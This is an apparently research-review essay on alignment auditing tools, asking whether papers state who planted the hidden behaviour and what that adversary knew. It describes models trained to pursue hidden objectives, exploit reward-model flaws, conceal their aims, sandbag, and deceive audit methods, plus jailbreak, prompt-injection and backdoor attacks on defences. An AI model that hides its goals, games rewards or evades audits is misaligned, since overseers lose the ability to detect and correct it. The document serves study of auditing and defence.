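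The standard adapter had some success on new fine-tunes when the category was familiar. For models based on Qwen3-14B, it correctly reported "safer", "riskier" or "unchanged" 71.6% of the time, compared with 64.6% for always giving the most common answer from the training set. When the category was also new, the adapter scored 47.0% and the constant answer 48.4%. For models based on Google's Gemma 3, the adapter scored 43.6% and the constant answer 51.0%. Yoshida and colleagues' redesigned adapter, which processes the fine-tune's changes separately, did better on new categories, scoring 56.3% for the Qwen models and 51.9% for the Gemma models. These results suggest that calibration on one set of models may carry over poorly to another, even when nobody is assumed to be hiding anything.

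*WaXup*, from Google DeepMind, uses 520 smaller fine-tunes that Shenoy's team released. It reports that an adapter trained in the usual way soon memorises its training models, and its results on AuditBench then decline slightly. Adding blends of two fine-tunes to the training set raised the share of correct answers by 4.7 percentage points, a relative gain of 31%, which implies a rise from about 15% to about 20%.

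The paper also proposes that adapters could certify fine-tuned open-source checkpoints, and mentions undetected malicious weight edits as one danger they might help with. Whoever publishes such a checkpoint has held the weights before the auditor, like the clinic's supplier, yet the main text contains no threat model. *WaXup* allows for the adapter to remain proprietary. That would make it harder for a publisher to plan around, but an adapter reused on every model is as hard to keep secret as a probe reused for years.

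## What do other audit tools and benchmarks assume about the adversary?

Merrill and zekem supported their complaint about unstated adversaries with three techniques they chose themselves. Most papers in a wider sample also don't name an adversary, but readers can often work out roughly who it would be from how the researchers built their test models. It is much harder to tell whether that adversary knew about the audit tool.

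Anyone choosing a tool needs to know who planted the behaviour, what that party could access or change, whether it knew about the tool, what the auditor trusts, and whether the tests included harmless models. In experiments, the researchers nearly always planted the behaviour themselves, so the reader needs to know which adversary they were standing in for. That adversary might be a customer, a supplier or the model itself, or the researchers may not have had one in mind.

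The papers discussed here are a sample of mostly well-known or recent work on finding hidden behaviour in language models, so a percentage calculated from them would not be a reliable estimate for the field.

### The auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes the best-known test of this kind. A "red team" trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden aim. Four "blue teams" of researchers, who knew nothing about its training, then investigated it.

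The red team invented 52 flaws in reward models, such as giving high scores to any recipe containing chocolate. It trained Claude on generated documents that presented these flaws as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model then exploited the other five as well. The 52 habits have nothing in common except that they are all supposed to earn a high score, so the red team concluded that the model was pursuing the score itself. The model readily admitted this at that stage, so the red team also trained it never to reveal its reasons, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

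The blue teams first investigated however they liked. They were then told one of the 52 habits and had to explain its cause and list the other habits with the same cause. Access to the model and data varied between teams. The three teams that had a representative sample of the training data succeeded, and the fourth, which had no training data, failed.

The teams chatted with the model and catalogued its quirks. They asked it to rate its own personality, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also wrote the opening words of its answers to make it reveal secrets, and some used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into components that are easier to interpret. The successful teams all made their breakthrough by finding the small part of the training data that described the reward-model flaws. They could then read the list of flaws or ask the model for it.

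One researcher on the best team found those documents in 90 minutes by looking for autoencoder components that were active on a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors". Anthropic later found that searching the training data for text with a similar meaning worked equally well. The autoencoder was more useful when the auditor started from a symptom, such as a recipe for a chocolate omelette. Searching the data for similar text returns only recipes, but some of the components active while the model wrote the recipe concerned reward-model flaws, and switching them on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

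Anthropic's summary compares the model to King Lear's daughters, who knew that their father was judging them. The adversary in that comparison is the model, and it controls only its answers. A hostile supplier in the red team's place would also have controlled which data the auditors saw, whereas the red team gave them a fair sample that included the documents explaining the model's behavior. The finding that training data was crucial therefore applies fairly well to a provider that holds its customer's data, but it is of little use to the clinic, whose supplier would leave those documents out.

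Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams and notes that real faults may not come with a small set of documents that explains them. The game also included no harmless model, so it couldn't show how often the teams would have wrongly flagged one.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Marks's team had got the original to reveal information about reward models by having it write as someone other than the assistant, which worked in 1.2% of samples with one version of the technique and 11.4% with another. Both rates were close to zero on the rebuilt model, probably because its makers had trained it to conceal its aim more thoroughly, though they also used a different base model and training method.

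The replication also shows why counting papers that use the words "threat model" would be misleading. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues call their threat model realistic because reward models do have flaws that AI models exploit. They use the term for a way training can go wrong, with no attacker involved.

### Fifty-six models trained not to confess

AuditBench, the set of models on which Shenoy's team tested its adapter, deliberately varies how the models are trained to conceal their behaviour. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) instilled each of 14 behaviours in two ways, then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which makes 56 models. All those in the main set are fine-tunes of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4. One always flatters the user. Another hard-codes the expected answers to impossible programming problems and presents this as a full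 solution. A third slightly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and a fourth gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.

The team instilled each behaviour by training the model on either transcripts or documents. The transcripts were 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. The documents were 40,000 texts the team wrote about imaginary tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour, so the model learned from descriptions of itself instead of examples.

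Many of the models then confessed when asked. Training them not to confess began with an automated questioner that collected confessions, which another model rewrote to leave out the secret. The milder training was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the rewritten answers. The stronger training, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), also used the original confessions as examples of what not to say. Models trained with KTO confessed less often. Models trained on documents confessed more readily than those trained on transcripts.

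These choices made a large difference to the audit results. Averaged over the tools, the investigating agent identified the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on the document models with SFT and 22.2% on the transcript models with KTO. In the harder group, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 tools than when it could only chat with the model, and no tool improved on chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points. Part of the gap may exist because the team tuned its tools on 12 models that had all had the milder treatment, and the averages appear to include those models.

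The best tool overall uses only the model's output. A helper model writes the beginnings of many texts, and the suspect model continues them as plain text, without the chat format. The agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs with this tool, compared with 35.5% with chat alone. Shenoy's team reported 59% for the adapter and 53% for its closest rival. If the two sets of runs are comparable, the adapter's lead over output-only tools is about one percentage point rather than six.

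AuditBench has no harmless models, but the results from one of its tools suggest what false alarms might look like. The tool adjusts a model's activations to make its answers more honest, and it lowered the agent's success rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models adjusted this way often claimed faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

For an auditor, SFT and KTO represent two adversaries, one better prepared than the other. Both are prepared only for questioning, because the training used prompts and the opening words of answers. Even so, on the KTO models, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse on average with tools that use activations than with chat alone.

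Sheshadri and colleagues justify the concealment training by referring to future models that might competently hide their misalignment, which suggests that the adversary is the model itself. That fits some of the behaviours badly. For example, it is easier to imagine a person planting a preference for Russia than a model acquiring one by accident, and that person would control the data or the weights as well as the answers. Sheshadri and colleagues don't claim to know which of their four recipes best represents a real hidden fault, and they recommend testing tools on several.

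### Comparing a fine-tune with its base

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, presents two tools that compare a fine-tune with a reference model. One is for auditors who have both sets of weights. It subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tune's, block by block, and uses a standard decomposition to turn each difference into a sum of simple patterns:

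Δ*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each *u* and *v* is a list of numbers, and σ is the size of the pattern. The patterns are ordered from largest to smallest. The tool keeps only the largest, on the theory that fine-tuning concentrates the new behaviour there. On AuditBench, it did substantially better than earlier methods on the document models but was close to the baseline on the transcript models.

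The other tool needs only the probabilities that the two models assign to each next word. It amplifies the differences between these probabilities to reveal words that the fine-tuned model suppresses in normal use. It performed as well as the white-box tool, and it can replace the base model with a reference made with a safety prompt.

The abstract names no adversary. The provider can rely on both sets of weights, but the clinic can rely only on the base model's.

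Safe LoRA, an older technique, also relies on a difference between weights. As Merrill and zekem describe it, the technique subtracts an unaligned model's weights from those of its aligned version, for example Llama 2 from Llama 2 Chat. The difference is a guide to how weights change when a developer makes a model safe, and it defines a "safe subspace" of permitted directions of change. If a fine-tune's changes stray too far outside this subspace, the user projects them back onto it, which removes the part that lies outside.

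Merrill and zekem object that this assumes a supplier who shapes what the model learns but makes no effort to hide it. They argue that a supplier who controls the weights could get a harmful model past the check. The assumption is more reasonable for a provider whose customers can influence the weights only through training.

### Putting activations and weights into words

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, take a list of activations *v* from the model under study and add it to the oracle's own activations *h* at a placeholder in the question, after scaling it to the same length:

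*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖

The auditor can ask the oracle in plain English what the model is trying to do. The oracle is trained on about a million examples, which use only the base model's activations, so it gets no activations from a fine-tuned model until the audit.

Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models that an earlier team had trained to keep secrets. Twenty of these models try to get the user to guess a word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box tool. On models that follow coded instructions and conceal them, the figures were 59% and 52%. Like a probe, an oracle relies on a fine-tune's internals resembling the base model's, and evidently they did often enough to produce these results. The makers of these fine-tunes had trained them to keep the secret out of their answers, but the experiments don't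 cover a maker who also wanted to mislead the oracle.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) raises another problem of interpretation. An oracle may simply reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, in which case an auditor could have learned as much by reading the text. The secret words are a better test in this respect because they don't appear in the text.

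Diff interpretation tuning, by Goel and colleagues, is an adapter that gets a fine-tuned model to describe its own training. *WaXup*, which builds on it, describes the original test. Each fine-tuned model behaves like a fan of some topic, such as Star Wars, but only when a prompt begins with a particular trigger. After training on 4,660 of these models, the adapter scored close to the maximum at naming the topics of 100 new ones. A hidden trigger suggests that someone planted it, but the account in *WaXup* doesn't identify that person or what they could access.

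*WaXup* also tests a milder form of the clinic's problem, in which the supplier is honest but trained its model with different settings from the auditor's. The standard adapter had to identify the ordinary task, such as translation, that each fine-tune was trained to do. After training on the smallest fine-tunes, it scored almost as well on ones with 64 times as many added numbers (3.89 out of 5) as on new ones of the same size (3.95).

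The adapter did much worse on the AuditBench models trained on documents and then with KTO, where it barely beat using no adapter. *WaXup* calls this the hardest setting in AuditBench, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues' agent did worst on models trained with transcripts and KTO. The two teams reported on versions of AuditBench with different base models, which may explain part of the disagreement. It also seems likely that the same concealment training hinders some tools more than others.

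### Including a harmless twin

A tester needs harmless models to distinguish a good detector from one that flags every model. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built five models that misbehave only when their instructions suggest that nobody will review the answers, and five controls that never misbehave. Ten questioning techniques failed to distinguish the two groups.

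Kane and colleagues' own tool trains a suspect model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour but updates only a small, random share *p* of the parameters. The idea is that a model that already has the behaviour needs less training to show it openly. They measure this with a ratio:

*R* = (behaviour score after training a share *p*) / (score after training all the parameters)

At 5% of the parameters, the tool separated all five bad models from their controls. It also worked on a behaviour nobody had planted. An earlier search had found that the open model Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code it never ran. The search had found no prompts that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. At 5%, *R* was 0.64 for the false claims and zero for the other two behaviours.

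Kane and colleagues also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the base model, Qwen3-14B. This is weaker evidence, because they picked models that showed their behaviour clearly, and a harmless fine-tune would have been a stricter control than the base model. The auditor must also suspect a particular behaviour before writing the examples. Kane and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't compared the tool with others in a realistic audit.

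*Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) names its adversary as either a person who tampers with a model or an unaligned AI. Over six rounds, a red team trained bad models, almost every one paired with a harmless twin that performed similarly on ordinary tasks, and a blue team tried to pick out the bad one using hints. In the first round, the bad image classifier labelled any picture with a small red triangle as a truck. With its best method, the blue team chose correctly 82% of the time without a hint and every time with one.

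Language models were harder to audit. In one round, the bad model claimed that incurable diseases have cures, and the blue team found no method that revealed this. But the team immediately noticed that only one of the two models had LoRA adapters. The red team had used LoRA to make the bad model, so a tool that only looked for adapters would have identified it without detecting any behaviour. A harmless model is a fair control only if it is made in the same way as the bad one.

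### How hard the adversary tries

Daniels, Moodley and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception*, criticise evaluations of audit methods for using only "a limited adversarial methodology". Researchers train test models to refuse questions about their secrets, or to withstand some of the questioning techniques, but they don't test a model that knows how the auditor will examine it. This fairly describes both the auditing game and AuditBench.

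Daniels and colleagues specify a different adversary, a misaligned model with knowledge of audit methods, the ability to reason about avoiding them, and the goal of doing so. They found that four existing audit methods became less accurate when the model under audit was prepared for them. They used two kinds of test model and tried each white-box method on only one. They also judged each method on single questions, whereas a real auditor could look for contradictions between answers from several methods. They think the limits of their experiment make its results too pessimistic, if anything. Their adversary never alters the weights, so the results do not describe what the clinic's supplier could do.

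### The assumptions side by side

In the table, "stated" means the paper gives the answer where it introduces the work or describes its methods and main experiments. "Inferable" means a reader can work it out from what the researchers did, and "absent" means neither applies. The last column records whether the tests included harmless models.

| Work | Who planted the behaviour | What that party could touch | Whether it knew the tool | What the auditor trusts | Harmless models |
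|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (auditing game) | Inferable: the model, after flawed training | Inferable: its answers | Inferable: it expects questions | Inferable: the sample of training data | None |
| Sheshadri and colleagues (AuditBench) | Inferable: the model itself | Inferable: its answers | Inferable: it expects questions | Inferable: for white-box tools, a likeness to the base model | None |
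| Shenoy and colleagues | Inferable: a customer | Inferable: training data | Absent | Inferable: the base model | In calibration only |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Absent | Absent | Absent | Inferable: a likeness to the base model | None in the secret-keeping tests |
| *WaXup* | Absent | Inferable: the weights | Absent | Inferable: the base model | Yes, but not to count false alarms |
| Kane and colleagues | Inferable: an accident, or the model itself | Inferable: its answers | Absent | Stated: controls believed to lack the behaviour | Yes |
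| Balappanawar and colleagues | Stated: a bad actor or an unaligned AI | Stated: training, or the model's instructions | Absent | Stated: one of the two models is sound | Yes |
| Daniels and colleagues | Stated: the model itself | Stated: its behaviour, not its weights | Stated: yes | Inferable: the weights | None |

Merrill and Medley's complaint is reasonably fair to these papers, and fairest about the adversary's knowledge, because only Daniels and colleagues state what the adversary knows. The complaint is too strong if it means that readers have no idea who the adversary is, since they can infer one for several of the papers. But two careful readers may infer different adversaries, as they did in the dispute over introspection adapters.

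The eight works are also not independent. Samuel Marks co-wrote four of them, and several teams tested their tools on AuditBench or on the same secret-keeping models. A gap in the description of one set of test models can therefore affect several papers.

Other auditing papers do state a threat model, or much of one. Egler and colleagues name an attacker who supplies a malicious dataset to a fine-tuning API. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026), on detecting models with their refusals removed, has a threat-model appendix and explicitly assumes an honest, attested reference. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) specifies the defender, who receives a finished model, as the clinic does.

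Work on auditing a service or platform tends to be more explicit about the adversary. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), the platform may change its answers to appear fair. The paper assumes the worst case, in which the platform can recognise the audit questions and sees them all before answering any. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which proposes running audits inside protected hardware, lists six security goals and describes adversaries who can intercept or forge messages between the components. It excludes attacks that only stop the service from working.

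Of the papers in the sample, *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) describes its adversary most fully. The adversary is a host that secretly swaps one model for another. It knows the published autoencoder, the auditor's library of probes, the decision threshold and the form of the scoring rule. The paper limits how many samples and training steps the adversary may use, and puts retraining the whole model out of scope. From these assumptions, a critic can tell which attacks would refute the paper's claims. The paper also accounts for false alarms. Each check has a 1% false positive rate, so a session with ten checks has at most a 10% chance of a false alarm.

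There appears to be no systematic review of how often papers on audit tools state a threat model. The closest work, *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), covers 65 papers about attacks through training data and records 34 traits of each, based on its own threat model. A similar review of audit tools could replace the impressions on which Merrill and Medley's claim now rests.

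## Why do papers on audit tools leave the adversary out?

Researchers who publish audit tools don't seem to have explained in print why they name no adversary, so any explanation has to be inferred from what they wrote about their aims and methods. Two explanations have good support: researchers replaced a human attacker with a reusable set of test models, and they worried more about the model itself than about customers or suppliers. Explanations based on scores, costs and the variety of people who use a tool are more speculative.

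### The first proposal had an attacker

*Automating Auditing* (Hubinger, 2021), a research proposal for the then-new organisation Redwood Research, still included an adversary. It described a game for three people. A judge specifies how a language model should behave, an attacker produces a model that breaks the specification, and an auditor has to describe what is wrong with the model. Hubinger took the idea from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, whose team at OpenAI used a similar game with other neural networks. In that game, one researcher might make a network label any picture containing both a cat and a dog as a rifle, and another had to work out the change from the network's internals.

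Hubinger's rules contain nearly everything a threat model needs. The attacker wants the worst violation the auditor will miss, and may train a new model, fine-tune an existing one or edit the weights by hand. The attacker also knows everything the auditor has done and plans to do. This is an adaptive, weight-side adversary. The auditor can examine the model's internals but has no training data or original model to compare it with. That leaves the auditor worse off than the clinic, which can probably download the base model.

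Hubinger feared that advanced AI systems would learn to deceive their overseers in ways that behavioural tests could not detect. He wasn't thinking of a dishonest supplier, but a human attacker gives the auditor a similar problem to practise on.

The attacker has a smaller role in the second half of the same proposal, which is about automating the auditor. There, Hubinger suggests training a language model on many altered models, each paired with a description of the alteration. In the simplest version, the altered models are fine-tunes, and the automated auditor learns to describe the data each was trained on. He adds that he isn't interested in automating the attacker. Almost five years later, Shenoy's team built its introspection adapter in much this way. But a stored fine-tune can't change in response to the auditor's plans, so the attacker's knowledge, which Hubinger had carefully specified,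 no longer plays a part.

### Why a fixed set of models took the attacker's place

*Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) gives a practical reason for the change. It proposes that an auditing researcher's job is to build tools that raise an AI auditing agent's success rate on a standard set of tests. In the comments below the post, Marks explains that a game between people is expensive and that auditors who know the answer can't play again. With an agent, a single researcher can repeat the game throughout a project.

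This explains why papers dropped the human auditor. They plausibly dropped the human attacker for the same reason, though this is an inference. Researchers can compare two tools fairly only if they try both on the same models. Test models also take a lot of work to make. Marks estimates that the one in Anthropic's auditing game took 8 to 12 person-months, and that he could make another in 1.5 to 3 person-months. An attacker who responded to every new tool would have to keep making new models, whereas any number of teams can reuse the 56 models in AuditBench.

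Researchers still use auditing games. LessWrong renamed its "auditing games" tag *AI Auditing*, but *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) kept the name and the format to study models that deliberately underperform. It found that further training reliably brought out the abilities these models were hiding but sometimes improved harmless models too, so an auditor who treated improvement as proof of sandbagging would have wrongly flagged some of them.

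The switch to fixed sets of models explains why the adversary in these tests doesn't respond to the audit tool, but not why so few papers name an adversary. The makers of a fixed set could still state whose work each model imitates, for instance that of a customer who had never heard of the tool.

### The worry was about the model

Researchers built many of these tools to catch problems that start in the developer's own training, which explains well why customers and suppliers are absent. Anthropic introduced its auditing game by warning that developers might inadvertently deploy AIs that are "right for the wrong reasons". Sheshadri and colleagues define alignment auditing as a search for "hidden or unintended behaviors". Marks asks for "detailed threat models", by which he means descriptions of what misaligned models, and the training that produces them, might look like.

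This explanation accounts less well for the rest of the omission. A model that conceals its aims is also an adversary. Hubinger was worried about such models, and he gave his attacker full knowledge of the audit. A commenter on Marks's post similarly argues that researchers may face a system that works against them and exploits their blind spots.

Security papers unconnected to alignment also leave the adversary vague, so alignment research is probably not the cause of the habit. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (2025) reviews security research that uses generative adversarial networks (pairs of neural networks trained against each other). Of 200 publications about detecting threats, 179 (89.5%) had a "general or unspecified" threat condition. That category includes papers that name a broad threat as well as papers that name none, so the share that name none is lower than 89.5%.

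Defences against backdoors are the closest comparison, because there too the defender is usually looking for something that somebody planted in a model. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) examined 183 papers on such defences and found that about 58% consider an adaptive attacker. The share was roughly 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences. This fits the idea that a research community's habits matter, but only about 48 of the papers came from security conferences, so a few papers could change the gap noticeably.

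The 58% figure needs some caution because Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that researchers "almost never" test defences against attackers who know about them. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless many papers discuss such an attacker without seriously testing one. Still, only one of the eight works compared in the previous section states what its adversary knows, so audit tools probably lag behind the most closely related research.

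### Scores, costs and mixed audiences

Researchers who compete on a benchmark's success rate have little reason to describe the adversary, because the description doesn't raise their score. Marks's proposal is the closest thing to documentary evidence for this, and it is fairly weak. He was describing a measure that the field might develop, and he wrote that only one high-quality test for open-ended audits existed in August 2025. Anthropic had already published its auditing game by then, so competition on a leaderboard can't explain what that paper left out. The pressure may be real now that several teams report results on AuditBench, but nobody has shown that it affects what they write.

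Marks's critics raised a related problem. Richard Ngo argued in the comments that a bad metric is worse than none because it leads people astray. Marks agreed with the principle but thought his metric could be a good one. Ryan Greenblatt worried that the test models would be too unlike the cases he finds most concerning. Current AI systems don't reliably conceal secret aims, so auditors can catch them with simple questioning, but he doesn't expect that to work on more dangerous systems.

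Marks warns that techniques that work on planted faults may fail on real ones. He suggests adding faults that arose naturally, such as the excessive flattery in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew. This would make the tests more realistic for a developer checking its own work but less relevant to the clinic, because nobody hid those faults on purpose.

The expense of testing against an adaptive adversary is better documented. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) points out that one new failure is often enough for a publishable paper on attacks, whereas a defence has to keep working against people who adapt to it. Repeating someone else's tests is slow too. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) started from 1,652 papers that might describe defences for image classifiers and similar systems, and ended with 51 usable implementations from 46 of them. (Missing code was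 only one reason for dropping a paper. Others weren't about defences at all, or were too similar to ones already chosen.)

Understandably, a small team might skip an expensive test, but it could still state in one sentence which adversary it had in mind. Perhaps some teams leave that sentence out because a reviewer who reads it may ask for the test, though this is a guess.

Finally, a paper may leave the adversary out because its tool has several kinds of user. Abad and colleagues say something similar about their own experiments, which follow no specific threat model because the defences they compare each rest on different assumptions. The makers of a general-purpose audit tool, such as the introspection adapter, could say the same. But makers whose tool has several kinds of user have more to write about the adversary, because a provider and a clinic need different answers.

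### Image classification went through this earlier

In the 2010s, researchers found that changes to a photograph too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier give the wrong answer. Many teams proposed defences, but the field tested them badly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences from papers accepted that year at a leading machine learning conference.

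Seven of the nine defences appeared strong because they disrupted the signal that standard attack programs follow, an effect Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. The programs failed even though images that could fool the classifiers still existed. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly. The other two held up, but their original claims were more modest. Under attack, classifiers using them still labelled 47% and 15% of images correctly, in tests that allowed different amounts of change to the images.

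All nine papers had threat models. They claimed that their defences resisted attackers with full access to the classifier, and Athalye and colleagues tested each defence within the limits its paper had set. The teams had also argued that their defences withstood adaptive attacks, but they hadn't tried hard enough to break them. One team had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible", and Athalye and colleagues went on to defeat its defence.

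The stated threat models made it possible to settle who was right, because nobody could reply that the critics had assumed the wrong attacker. The dispute over introspection adapters ended with roughly that reply.

The following year Carlini and colleagues turned these lessons into a checklist for researchers. It includes stating a threat model, testing against adaptive attacks, and releasing code and trained models. It also includes reporting the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images, because a defence can look strong while ruining normal performance. They warned against following the list mechanically, because they expected some useless defences to satisfy every item and knew that some of the strongest did not.

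*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences that their makers tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen recent defences and got past all of them. A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without redesigning it for the new one. They concluded that nobody can automate this kind of test, because each defence needs its own attack.

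When researchers moved on to language models, many of them dropped the habit. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-examined twelve defences against jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its rules, and prompt injections, in which someone plants instructions in material the model reads. Most of the original papers reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. They consider adaptive testing of these defences worse than it was in adversarial machine learning a decade earlier, partly because researchers keep reusing fixed lists of known attack prompts. Like a fixed set of test models, these lists are weak tests because nobody wrote them with the new defence in mind.

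*Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey of AI systems that act on a user's behalf, likewise reports that most researchers test defences statically. Papers on backdoors follow some of the rules better and others worse. Abad and colleagues found that about 80% of papers provide source code, but most don't discuss how the defence affects a clean model, and only nine of the 183 report measurements of how well hidden the attack was.

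Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all four works by Athalye, Carlini, Tramèr, Nasr and their colleagues, so this history is partly one group's judgement of other people's research. But the central results don't depend on trusting that group. Tramèr's team contacted the makers of all thirteen defences. All but one team replied, and everyone who replied accepted that the attacks worked.

The term "white-box" also causes some confusion, because in security research it normally describes what the attacker can see, while in papers on auditing, as in Casper's classification of access, it describes what the auditor can see. An audit paper can therefore use the term throughout without describing the adversary. Athalye and colleagues had already complained that security researchers used such labels inconsistently, and listed what an attacker might know instead of relying on them.

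### When the explainer has something to hide

Another precedent comes from research on post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of why a model made a decision, produced after the fact. A bank might use one to tell an applicant which facts counted most against a loan. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt et al., 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. A developer debugging its own model wants an informative explanation, whereas a company facing a complaint may only want one that the complainant and any outside examiner can't contest.

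Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations are poor evidence in the second situation because a decision has no single correct explanation. The model represents the world only coarsely and incompletely, and even within that representation, no account of a decision is uniquely right. The company can therefore offer whichever account suits it, without having to design its model to fool a particular explanation method.

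An auditor of a fine-tune usually chooses the tool, so the suspected party has less freedom than that company. But the distinction applies here too. Many audit tools began as ways for researchers to understand models they had made themselves. A result that is informative about those models may be poor evidence about a model from someone with a reason to mislead.

### The case for leaving the adversary out

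There is a respectable argument for ignoring adversaries at first, and it rests on the difference between average and worst-case performance. Let *d*(*m*) be the share of audits in which a tool flags the harmful model *m*. A tester with *n* harmful models can easily calculate the average:

*D*(average) = [*d*(*m*₁) + *d*(*m*₂) + … + *d*(*m*ₙ)] / *n*

Against an adversary *A* who knows the tool, the number that matters is the lowest:

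*D*(worst, *A*) = the minimum of *d*(*m*) over all the harmful models *m* that *A* could make

Carlini and colleagues draw the same distinction for image classifiers. A few hundred random samples may be enough to estimate an average, but testers usually can't find the exact worst case, so they have to search for bad cases and hope they found the important ones. It makes sense to begin with the average, because there is little point in searching for the worst case if a tool already misses most models that weren't designed to defeat it.

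In his comments on Marks's post, Fabien Roger, who worked on Anthropic's auditing game, says he expects most of the value at this stage to come from finding test models on which existing methods score close to zero, and new methods that score close to 100% on them. He thinks a gain from 50% to 60% matters much less. Researchers who are still looking for improvements that large can reasonably postpone asking who planted the behaviour.

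Some researchers also think that worst-case attackers already get too much attention. *How (not) to hack AI?*, a talk at a 2025 machine learning workshop, argued that elaborate optimised attacks took up a disproportionate share of the literature on jailbreaks, while researchers mostly ignored the very common attackers who simply keep a conversation going over several turns. But the talk opened by claiming that the field needs better threat models, so its argument supports choosing a realistic adversary but not leaving that choice unstated.

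Another reason is that many audits look for accidents. A provider may want to know whether a customer's innocent data has weakened a model's safeguards. Scoring an audit tool against a determined adversary would understate its usefulness for this purpose. The tool's average score across test models is the right measure, as long as those models resemble the ones that accidents actually produce.

These are good reasons to run tests without an adversary, and authors who do so can state that they assume no adversary and that their detection rate applies only to faults nobody tried to hide. Athalye and colleagues ask for roughly this kind of claim, specific enough for someone else to test. The worst-case figure is undefined without a stated *A*.

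The sentence wouldn't be true of every paper. AuditBench and Anthropic's auditing game use models trained not to reveal what they had learned, and a model with an accidental fault hasn't normally been trained to deny it. The researchers have already assumed that something is hiding the behaviour, so they would need to say what it is.

Once other people rely on a paper's results, the early stage of the research is no longer a good reason to leave the adversary out. Marks wrote that if one family of techniques scored well, he, his colleagues and researchers at other companies would probably use it to audit new models before release. Developers already cite such results. Redwood Research criticised a risk report on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview partly because the auditing games cited in it were "not clearly representative" of the situation they were meant to inform. A specialist may be able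 to work out the intended adversary from how researchers trained their test models, but someone reading a risk report to judge whether a model is safe is unlikely to.

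## What can an audit show when the adversary supplies only training data?

An auditor is best placed when the adversary can choose only the training examples. A provider that offers a fine-tuning API is in this position because it keeps the original model, the data and the training records, and its own code produced the weights. If the fine-tuned model does something the original didn't, the cause is the data or a side effect of training on it.

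If a batch of examples looks odd, the provider can also retrain the model without it and see whether the behaviour disappears, which the clinic can't do. Microsoft tells users of its fine-tuning service that repeating a job with the same settings and random seed should give the same result, with rare exceptions, which makes such comparisons easier to interpret.

But the provider still has to find the behaviour. The data may include thousands of examples that each look innocent, and the model may behave normally until someone phrases a question in the right way. Egler and colleagues measured how much the provider's advantages help.

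### The adversary they had in mind

Egler and colleagues state their assumptions before describing any experiment. They assume an adversary who "can upload a custom fine-tuning dataset" to a provider of a leading, safety-trained model, and who then queries the fine-tuned model "with the objective of eliciting model capabilities for harmful misuse".

Egler and colleagues consider a narrow kind of adversary, a customer that wants a model to help it do harm and so is also the model's user. Another customer might want to harm other people who use the model, as the clinic's supplier would if it tuned its patient-intake model through the API. Egler and colleagues tell their agent to look for harmful answers to innocent questions, but they included an attack in the test only after confirming that it made the model comply with harmful requests. Their results are therefore weak evidence about a model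 that refuses such requests properly but quietly favours certain drugs.

They also leave out what the adversary knows. The attacks came from the existing literature, so nobody had designed them to get past this agent. Egler and colleagues report that their own attempts to distract the agent failed, but they think a sophisticated adversary might succeed.

### How the agent works

The auditing agent is Claude Sonnet 4 with instructions and tools, but no further training. Egler and colleagues couldn't use the larger Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse to handle some of the material. The agent decides which tools to use and when to stop, then gives the fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10, where 0 to 2 means minimal risk and 9 or 10 means severe and systematic safety failures. The provider chooses a threshold and flags every model that scores at or above it.

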